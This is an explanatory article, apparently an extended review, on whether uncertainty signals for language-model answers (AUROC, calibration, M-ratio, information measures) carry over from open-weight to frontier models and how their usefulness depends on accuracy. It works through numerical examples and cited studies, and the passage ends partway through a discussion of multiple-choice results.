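# Whether uncertainty signals carry over from open-weight to frontier models, and why their usefulness depends on capability

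## What is an uncertainty signal, and what makes one useful?

People ask large language models about medicine, law, programming and most other subjects. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. An uncertainty signal is a number attached to an answer that should be lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong. It can come from the probabilities the model computes while writing, from asking the model how sure it is, or from counting how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

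Researchers develop most of these signals on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Frontier models, the most capable at any given date, are mostly closed. A company runs them on its own machines, and customers send and receive text through a programming interface. So a person who wants to know which of a frontier model's answers to check is mostly relying on findings about other models. The developers' documents help little. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none that reported whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

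### Answering only when confident

The simplest use of an uncertainty signal is selective prediction, which means answering only when confidence is high enough. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. The system computes a confidence score for each answer and compares it with a fixed threshold. It gives the answer if the score is at or above the threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions, and selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. The paper studies models that describe images, but the definitions don't depend on that.

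The table lists ten example answers, six correct and four wrong, in order of confidence. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at each row's confidence.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 10% | 100% |
| 0.90 | correct | 20% | 100% |
| 0.85 | correct | 30% | 100% |
| 0.80 | correct | 40% | 100% |
| 0.75 | wrong | 50% | 80% |
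| 0.60 | correct | 60% | 83% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 70% | 71% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 80% | 63% |
| 0.40 | correct | 90% | 67% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 60% |

A system that answers all ten questions gets six right, an accuracy of 60%. With the threshold at 0.75, it answers five and gets four right, so accuracy rises to 80%. But it also withholds two correct answers, scored at 0.60 and 0.40, along with three wrong ones. Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, which no uncertainty signal can determine.

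Researchers call a signal's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones discrimination. To compare signals on it without first choosing a threshold, they mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a signal that ranks answers at random and 1 for one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. In the other four, the wrong answer at 0.75 ranks above the correct ones at 0.60 and 0.40, and the wrong answers at 0.55 and 0.50 rank above the correct one at 0.40.

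### Calibration is a separate property

A signal is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If the ten answers are grouped into two sets of five, the more confident five have an average confidence of 0.85 and are right 80% of the time, while the other five average 0.47 and are right 40% of the time. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.07, so the calibration error is 0.06, which is small.

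If the model instead gave all ten answers a score of 0.60, its calibration error would fall to zero, because it is right 60% of the time. But every pair would be tied, so AUROC would drop to 0.5, and any threshold would accept either all ten answers or none. Similarly, a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust.

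Scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.83 and a threshold of 0.375 picks out the same five answers as before. But the calibration error of the same two groups rises from 0.06 to 0.27. Some measures, such as the Brier score, respond to both ranking and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.18 for the original scores and 0.24 for the constant 0.60, so the original scores, which carry information, do better on this measure even though the constant has the lower calibration error.

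Sarkar and colleagues cite Chow's 1970 finding that when a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, its largest class probability is the best possible score for selective prediction. This is compatible with the points above because the finding requires a probability that is right for each individual question, while the usual measures of calibration check only averages over groups.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures ranking, harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale. Ranking seems more important for deciding which answers to trust, because an operator with some labelled examples can rescale a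 badly scaled signal, but no rescaling that keeps the order can repair a poor ranking. Calibration matters when someone reads the number as a probability, as when a doctor weighs 80% confidence against 95%.

Improving one property does not reliably improve the other. In experiments on image classifiers, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that popular calibration methods often made confidence worse at separating correct from wrong predictions. According to the paper, these methods often only bring average confidence into line with accuracy.

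### The families of signal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for each candidate token before choosing one. Token-probability signals are calculated from these probabilities. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.68. Longer answers get lower products whether or not they are correct, so researchers often adjust for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens. Here that is the cube root, 0.88. Another option is to use the lowest single probability, 0.80. *UQLM* (2025), a paper on a software package for computing such signals, reports that these methods add no delay or cost, because the model has already computed the probabilities. However, they measure the probability of a particular wording. A model may divide its probability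 between "Paris" and "the city of Paris" and so appear unsure, even though both wordings give the same answer.

Verbalised confidence is the level of confidence a model states in its reply when asked. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates numeric statements ("80%") from hedges in ordinary language, which must then be converted into numbers. Either kind is available for almost any task. But as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the result depends on how the request is phrased, and it conflates whether the model has any internal indication that it is unsure with whether its words express that accurately.

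A model's stated confidence can also be of little use. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded four models working as agents, carrying out tasks over as many as 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Self-evaluation means showing a model its own answer and asking whether the answer is true. The signal, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "true". It requires one extra generation per answer. Because P(True) is a token probability, computing it requires the same access as other token-probability signals. Someone without that access can approximate it by asking the question many times and counting the "true" replies, but this takes many extra generations per answer instead of one.

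Sampling agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer when the user runs the same question several times. If four of five runs give the same answer, the score is 0.8. The scale is coarse, since two runs can yield only 0.5 or 1, and with free text someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Repeated runs take more compute with reasoning models, because each run generates a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 1.

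The last family of signals comes from the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while answering a question. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on those states to predict whether the answer is correct. Training a probe requires access to the states and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### What a closed model lets its users read

Surveys classify these methods by the model access they need, but their labels differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) has three levels: black-box methods use only text, gray-box methods also use some additional information, such as token probabilities, and white-box methods use the model's internal states. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box. A "white-box" result may therefore require access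 to the whole model, or only to token probabilities that an interface might supply.

Verbalised confidence and sampling agreement work through any interface that returns text. Customers of a closed model cannot use probes, though the company that runs it can. Token probabilities and P(True) depend on what the company chooses to return, which is now very little for the strongest models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to drop any request for token probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Even where the setting is available, a model with its reasoning switched off is not the system that people consult on hard questions, and its probabilities describe different answers from those it gives with reasoning on.

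Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves that field empty in its reply. It also returns only one answer per call, and for recent models it rejects requests to lower the randomness of the output. Measuring agreement between answers therefore means paying for repeated calls at the default randomness.

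Google introduced this access and later removed it from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended for all the 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user posted the error message and added that the same request had worked until that day.

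It is not clear how much users lose when they can't use white-box methods. *The Origins of Stochasticity* describes these methods as more precise because they use richer information. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. Combining signals that need only text can also improve results. Del and colleagues ran each question twice and averaged the stated confidence with the agreement between the runs. Compared with stated confidence from a single run, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 in mathematics, and from about 0.69 to 0.75 in a group of subjects that includes law, history and business.

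### Three meanings of "transfer"

Those last figures come from three mid-sized open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Anyone could use the same method on a closed frontier model, since it needs only text. Whether the finding would transfer depends on which part of it the user wants to carry over.

The user may want to keep the same threshold when moving from the open-weight model to a second model. Suppose that answering only at 0.75 or above gave an error rate of 20% on the open-weight model, as it does in the ten-answer table. Suppose the second model gets the same ten questions right and wrong, in the same order of confidence, but reports numbers from the upper half of the scale, so that 0.30 becomes 0.65, 0.50 becomes 0.75 and 0.95 becomes 0.975. AUROC is still 0.83, but eight answers now meet the old threshold and three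 of them are wrong, an error rate of 37.5%. The user couldn't detect this from the new scores alone and would need marked answers from the second model.

Or the user may want to keep the choice of method, expecting that whatever ranked answers best on the open-weight models will also rank them best on the frontier model. This can hold even if every threshold has to change, but the best method can also change with the subject when the model stays the same. With two runs per question, stated confidence beat sampling agreement on average in all three of the subject groups that Del and colleagues tested. Agreement did better in law, by 0.61 to 0.59, and on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, by 0.83 to 0.67. The AIME margin is uncertain because there were only 60 problems, but the law result rests on 1,101 questions. Del and colleagues also give a reason why the choice of method may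 not carry over between kinds of model. A reasoning model may try and discard many solutions within a single run, so one run may already contain some of the uncertainty that an ordinary model shows only over several.

A general pattern, such as "stronger models discriminate better" or "signals work better in mathematics than in law", can carry over even when no threshold or ranking of methods does. It is the least useful of the three to someone running a system, because it gives no error rate and a tendency across many models may not hold for the one in use. Evidence that a pattern holds does not show that a method or a threshold would carry over, though it is sometimes presented as if it did.

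In the pattern about stronger models, "stronger" can refer to capability or competence. Capability is a model's general strength across many tasks, roughly what a leaderboard ranks. Competence is its success rate on the task at hand, so a highly capable model can have low competence on obscure questions. The difference matters because a signal's usefulness can change a great deal even when capability doesn't. Averaged over the three models of Del and colleagues, stated confidence from a single run had an AUROC of 0.79 on business questions and 0.57 on law questions, the latter not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

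## Why would a signal's usefulness depend on what the model can do?

One possible reason for the gap between business and law is that the three models had less knowledge of law. Limited knowledge of a subject makes it harder for a model to answer correctly, and it should also make it harder to tell which of its answers are right. Psychologists have long studied the link between people's knowledge and their ability to judge their own answers, and their theory predicts how strong that link should be.

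### The evidence behind an answer also limits confidence

Signal detection theory describes an observer who chooses between two possibilities from noisy evidence, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory treats the evidence on each sentence as a single number. The numbers for positive sentences follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and those for negative sentences follow another curve of the same width, centred on a lower number. Because the curves overlap, some negative sentences produce higher numbers than some positive ones. If both kinds of sentence are equally common, the observer is right most often by answering "positive" whenever the number is above the midpoint between the two centres.

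The observer's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the formula for estimating it from the answers alone: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A hit rate of 84% converts to about 1 and a false-alarm rate of 16% to about −1, so d′ is about 2.

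An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same number. The farther the evidence is from the midpoint, the more strongly it favors one curve over the other. If the evidence lies x standard deviations from the midpoint, the probability that the answer is right is 1/(1 + e^(−d′x)). With a d′ of 2, this is 55% when x is 0.1 and 95% when x is 1.5. With a d′ of 0.5, it is only 51% and 68% at the same distances. An observer with low sensitivity rarely has grounds for high confidence, so its right and wrong answers get similar confidence scores.

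Integrating over the two curves gives the AUROC of an ideal observer's confidence:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Under the theory's assumptions, an observer can't exceed these values, though it can fall below them by using its evidence badly. A low AUROC may therefore mean only that the task is hard. At a d′ of 0, the observer gets half the answers right by luck. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call such correct answers "flukes" and point out that no amount of introspection could separate them from the errors.

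The ceilings hold only if the answer and the confidence draw on the same evidence. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, simulated an observer with an "actor" that answers and a "rater" that judges the answer. The actor had a d′ of 1 and was right 69% of the time. When Dayan gave the rater precise evidence of its own about the right answer, the rater's confidence ratings were as good as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 4.5. A language model that checks its answer after giving it might benefit in the same way, if the check brings in new evidence.

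There is also some evidence of people exceeding the ceiling at the bottom of the table. *Blind Insight*, a psychology study, looked at 33 people who did no better than chance at judging whether items were grammatical. They were right less often than chance when they said they were guessing, and about half the time when they had some confidence. So their confidence carried a little information even though their answers, taken together, carried none. But the overall effect of confidence on accuracy was marginal (p = 0.059), so this is only weak evidence of an exception.

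### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

If one model has an AUROC of 0.80 and another has 0.66, the second may be worse at judging its own answers, or the questions may just be harder for it. Psychologists separate the two possibilities with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which measures how much of the available evidence reaches the confidence ratings. For example, an unbiased observer with a d′ of 2 could reach an AUROC of 0.80. If its confidence ratings reach an AUROC of only 0.66, it is doing as well as an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, so its M-ratio is 0.5.

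Servajean and Servajean applied this to three models: GPT-5, which was a frontier model in 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three two-choice tasks and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the sentiment task, it said whether a text was positive or negative. In the source task, it said whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In the missing-word task, it said whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The models judged 20,000 texts in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others.

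| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
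| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's rows show the problem with comparing AUROC across tasks. Its AUROC drops from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, but its M-ratio is about the same on both, at 0.69 and 0.71. It used a similar fraction of its evidence to judge itself on both tasks, but had much less evidence about missing words. GPT-5's M-ratio is also steady across the tasks, while its AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87. Across all nine rows, the rank correlation between d′ and AUROC is 0.9. Because this figure comes from only three models and three tasks, it is better read as an illustration of the theory than as an estimate of the link's general strength.

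AUROC and the M-ratio can even rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the source task (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). AUROC matters for choosing which answers to trust here, because DeepSeek's confidence is better at separating right sentiment answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio matters more for judging whether a model's self-assessment will carry over to a new task. It also varies by task within a model, since Mistral's was 0.90 on sentiment but 0.69 on missing words.

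Difficulty does not explain all the low scores. An ideal observer with Mistral's d′ of 1.24 on the missing-word task would have an AUROC of about 0.70, well above Mistral's actual 0.55. Mistral's M-ratio accounts for part of the gap. The rating scale probably accounts for much of the rest, because outside the sentiment task Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels. Many pairs of right and wrong answers therefore had the same confidence rating, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

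In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. All three generally became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and GPT-5 shifted clearly in every task. This shift moved the cut-off between the two answers but left d′ about the same in most cases, as the theory predicts, because a more cautious cut-off adds no evidence.

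### Why the M-ratio doesn't suit most questions

Studies disagree about how well the M-ratio removes the effect of difficulty. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people and found that many depend strongly on task performance. Of two earlier studies Rahnev reviews, one found that the M-ratio does not depend strongly on performance, while the other found that every measure it examined, including the M-ratio, correlated significantly with d′. Servajean and Servajean report that Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default.

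A bigger problem for language models is that the M-ratio requires a choice between two answers, and most questions people ask a model have no fixed options. Servajean and Servajean say that one could relabel the answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and proceed as before, but that this may break the measure's assumptions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that the measure is undefined for open-ended questions. Without a two-way choice, an analyst has to calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio then comes out near 1 for any model, and any remaining variation reflects the shapes of the two confidence distributions. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew the results.

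*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports M-ratios for six models on two multiple-choice tests and a set of free-answer mathematics problems, including 0.92 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its d′ measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at one threshold, and its meta-d′ measures the same kind of separation at other thresholds. Neither measures task performance, so by Cacioli's argument their ratio can't correct for it. The M-ratios put the six models in the same order as the paper's AUROC figures do. They may still be useful for comparing ways of asking one model for its confidence, which is mainly how Dai and Wang used them.

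### Measuring information instead

Dayan proposed a measure that doesn't assume bell curves and works for any kind of question. It starts with the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, measured as entropy. If the model is right with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This is 1 bit when p is 50% but only about 0.29 bits when p is 95%, because the answer is already very likely to be right. Learning the model's confidence usually lowers the average uncertainty, and the size of that reduction is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. Dividing it by the original entropy gives a score from 0, when confidence provides no information about correctness, to 1, when correctness can be known from confidence alone.

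In Dayan's worked example, a person judged which way a striped pattern tilted on 998 trials and got 855 right, so the entropy of correctness is 0.593 bits. The person was highly confident on 420 trials and got 415 of them right, which leaves an entropy of 0.093 bits. On the other 578 trials, the person got 440 right, which leaves 0.793 bits. The weighted average is about 0.498 bits, so confidence removed 0.094 bits, or 0.16 of the original entropy, which is the normalised score. The same counts give an AUROC of about 0.73, so a signal whose information score looks low can have a respectable AUROC.

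Dividing by entropy matters most for very accurate models. In Dayan's calculations, the raw information in an ideal observer's confidence first rises with d′ and then falls, because an observer that is almost always right leaves little uncertainty to remove. The normalised score corrects for this, but it increases with the number of confidence levels if the observer uses the extra levels well. It also doesn't account for direction, so a signal that was reliably higher on wrong answers would score as well as one that was reliably higher on right answers.

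Cacioli used the normalised score on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence signal. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the scores ran from 0.15 for Gemma-2-Instruct to 0.30 for Llama-3-Base. On Natural Questions, another factual question set, they ran from 0.09 to 0.16. All four models scored lowest on science and technology. They answered between 48% and 63% of TriviaQA questions correctly, a range in which entropy hardly changes, so the score put the models in the same order as AUROC.

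These scores depend on how the researcher marks the answers. Cacioli's earlier marking program rejected correct answers when they appeared in a longer sentence, and for one model it missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct. After the correction, the measured accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose by 13 points, and its information score on TriviaQA fell from 0.33 to 0.21.

### Known, misbelieved and guessed answers

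A bell curve may describe the evidence behind judgments about tilt or tone, but it often doesn't fit factual questions. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* that people answering general-knowledge questions sometimes report either very high or very low confidence, with few cases in between, depending on whether they know the answer.

The pattern greatly affects how useful confidence can be. Meyen and colleagues proved limits on how well confidence can rank right answers above wrong ones in a two-choice task, assuming that both answers are equally common, that confidence is calibrated and that the observer always picks the likelier answer. For a given accuracy, the ranking is best when the observer either knows each answer for certain or guesses blindly. Their limits imply that the maximum AUROC rises with accuracy, from 0.78 at 69%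 accuracy to 0.91 at 84%. An ideal observer with bell-curve evidence would reach 0.66 and 0.80 at the same accuracies.

A simple model extends this idea to other kinds of question and adds firm mistakes. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to a real system. Divide the questions into three groups:

- A share k is known. The language model answers these correctly, and the signal is high.
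- A share m is misbelieved. The language model answers these wrongly, and the signal is just as high as for the known ones.
- The language model guesses the rest, with success rate g, and the signal is low.

Accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k − m)g. Among the correct answers, a fraction k/a has a high signal. Among the wrong ones, the fraction is m/(1 − a). Now pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. The signal ranks them properly if the correct one is high and the wrong one is low, and it ties if both are high or both are low. Counting ties as half gives

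AUROC = ½(1 + k/a − m/(1 − a)).

AUROC therefore falls because of lucky guesses, which are correct answers with a low signal, and confident errors, which are wrong answers with a high signal.

Suppose each question has four options, so that g = 0.25, and models have no misbeliefs. A model that knows 5% of the answers is right 29% of the time, but more than four in five of its correct answers are lucky guesses. A signal that perfectly distinguishes the answers it knew from its guesses has an AUROC of only 0.59. An equally perfect signal has an AUROC of 0.97 for a model that knows 80% of the answers, which is right 85% of the time and owes few of its correct answers to luck. The weaker model's signal looks nearly useless because AUROC measures how well a signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and a lucky guess counts as correct.

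Blind guesses rarely succeed when answers are free-form. A guess at the year a minor treaty was signed, for example, is almost always wrong, so g is close to 0. If g = 0 and the model has no misbeliefs, it knows every answer it gets right, and AUROC is 1 whether it knows 95% of the answers or 5%. A system that relied on the weaker model's signal would still answer only one question in 20. So low competence forces discrimination towards chance when most correct answers are lucky guesses, but not necessarily when guesses rarely succeed.

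The number of options affects how low confidence can reasonably fall. In a two-choice task, an observer who thought its answer was probably wrong would switch to the other one, so its confidence in a considered answer never has reason to drop below 50%. With free answers, a model can have good reason to doubt its answer without having a better one.

Experiments with people support the part of this argument about guessing. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) analysed six experiments in which students answered four-option mathematics problems and rated their confidence. Students who scored higher also appeared better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Simulations suggested that this was at least partly an artefact, because lucky guesses lowered weaker students' measured discrimination the most. In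 a final experiment, the link between score and discrimination appeared in a multiple-choice test but not in a free-response one. Lucky guesses affect the measurement in the same way for language models, even if models differ from students in other respects.

Cacioli's results hint at the same thing in language models. Each model answered the open-ended questions at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. Higher temperatures lowered accuracy, but for three of the four models the normalised information in the signal stayed nearly the same. Lower accuracy here doesn't mean the model knows less, so this supports only the claim that accuracy can fall with little change in the information in confidence when there are no options to guess among.

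Misbeliefs weaken the signal most in strong models. Suppose a model gives free-form answers, knows 95% of them, has misbeliefs about 4% and guesses wrongly on the remaining 1%. Then 80% of its errors have the same high signal as its correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.60 and the normalised information is about 0.16. A model that has the same 4% of misbeliefs but knows only 5% of the answers has an AUROC of 0.98, because misbeliefs are a tiny part of its errors. The table keeps misbeliefs at 4% and varies how much the model knows.

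| Known | Accuracy, four options | AUROC, four options | Accuracy, free answers | AUROC, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.56 | 5% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.85 | 50% | 0.96 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.85 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.76 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.58 | 95% | 0.60 |

On four-option questions, AUROC rises and then falls as a model's knowledge grows. Lucky guesses keep it low at first, and confident errors lower it later. On free-answer questions, it only falls. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. One that compared weak models with middling ones on a multiple-choice test would find that the stronger models' signals are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while one that compared strong models on free answers could find the opposite.

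In this example, AUROC falls at the end because misbeliefs stay at 4% while guesses run out. If training removed misbeliefs as fast as ignorance, and the model that knows 95% of the answers misbelieved only 1%, its AUROC with free answers would be 0.90. Whether AUROC falls depends on the share of the remaining errors that are confident, which can't be inferred from accuracy alone. In a trivia test in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both right about 93% of the time. The paper's percentages imply that, when asked separately whether they knew the answers, Gemini said yes for about 88% of the questions it got wrong, and Claude for about 53%.

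A signal can also do worse than chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of the questions on a four-option test, confidently believes wrong answers to 30%, and guesses the rest. Its confident answers are right a quarter of the time, as often as its guesses, so AUROC is 0.5. If it holds any more false beliefs, AUROC drops below 0.5 and its confident answers are less likely to be right than its guesses. Tests built around popular misconceptions are an obvious place to look for this.

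The model simplifies reality in at least two ways. It treats every guess alike, but a language model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If the signal is a little higher on such guesses, AUROC will be higher than the formula gives. The model also assumes that the signal perfectly separates knowing from guessing. Real signals are noisier, which usually lowers AUROC. An observed value such as the 0.57 on law questions could therefore come from lucky guesses, confident errors or a poor signal, and AUROC alone isn't enough to determine which.

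### The same AUROC can support very different coverage

An operator usually wants to know how many questions the system can answer while keeping errors below some limit. This depends on accuracy even if AUROC does not change. AUROC ignores how many answers are correct and how many are wrong, but the error rate above a threshold depends on those numbers as well as on the scores. For the answers that a system accepts,

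odds of being right = a/(1 − a) × (share of correct answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted).

The first factor is the odds before any selection. AUROC reflects only the shares in the second factor.

Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are 1.19 standard deviations apart. AUROC is then 0.80 at any accuracy. If the operator will accept errors in 10% of the answers given, the system can cover the following share of questions:

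| Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage with 10% errors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 30% | 2% |

An error rate of 10% among accepted answers means nine correct answers for every wrong one. A model with 60% accuracy starts with 1.5 correct answers for every wrong one, so the threshold has to accept correct answers at six times the rate it accepts wrong ones. At 30% accuracy it has to accept them at 21 times the rate, and only the very highest scores are that selective. A weaker model can therefore be far less useful even if its signal is equally good.

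A system can also have the better signal and still be less useful. Cacioli's four models ranked in the same order by how informative their confidence was and by how much accuracy they gained from abstaining. But a large gain from a low starting accuracy can still leave too many errors. Of the two free-answer models with 4% misbeliefs, the weak one knows 5% of the answers and has an AUROC of 0.98. If it answers only when its signal is high, it covers 9% of the questions and gets 44% of those wrong, so no threshold brings its error rate near a 10% limit. The strong one knows 95% of the answers and has an AUROC of 0.60, and it meets the limit by answering everything, with 5% errors. Its signal adds little, since abstaining whenever the signal is low would only reduce the error rate to 4%.

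## Do larger and more accurate models give more useful confidence?

The guessing model predicts that on multiple-choice tests, a language model's confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones better as the model's accuracy rises further above chance, because fewer of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Several studies have compared enough models to check this, though most of those models are open-weight.

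### A strong correlation on multiple-choice questions

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models, 12 of them open-weight. All are from 2024 or earlier and are weak by current standards. Each model answered five sets of multiple-choice questions by giving a letter, under two wordings of the instructions. The signal was the probability the model assigned to that letter. The table shows averages over the five sets for nine of the models.

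| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, more accurate models tended to have higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Parameter count was less strongly related to AUROC, with a correlation of 0.58 among the 12 open-weight models. But more accurate models were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about half the time (p = 0.47).

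Plaut and colleagues suggest that the link between accuracy and AUROC may extend to future models. But the correlation depends heavily on the weakest and strongest models. Among the eight models with accuracies between 52% and 69%, it is about −0.1. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, yet their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76. Accuracy would therefore be little help in predicting which of two similarly accurate models has the better signal.

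SOLAR's low score comes partly from how the signal is calculated. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. When Plaut and colleagues used the logit of the chosen letter instead of its probability, SOLAR's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.65. The same change lowered Llama 3 70B's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.73.

The overall trend is about what lucky guesses would produce. MMLU, one of the five sets, consists of four-option exam questions in many subjects. Llama 2 7B got 40% of them right and GPT-4 Turbo got 81%. If neither model had any misbeliefs, a perfect signal would have an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.96 for GPT-4 Turbo, a difference of 0.21. The observed AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.85, a difference of 0.23. Both signals fell short of the ideal by a similar amount, so GPT-4 Turbo's advantage may come mostly from having fewer lucky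 guesses. Lucky guesses can't explain why SOLAR fell much further short, with 0.63 against an ideal of 0.88.

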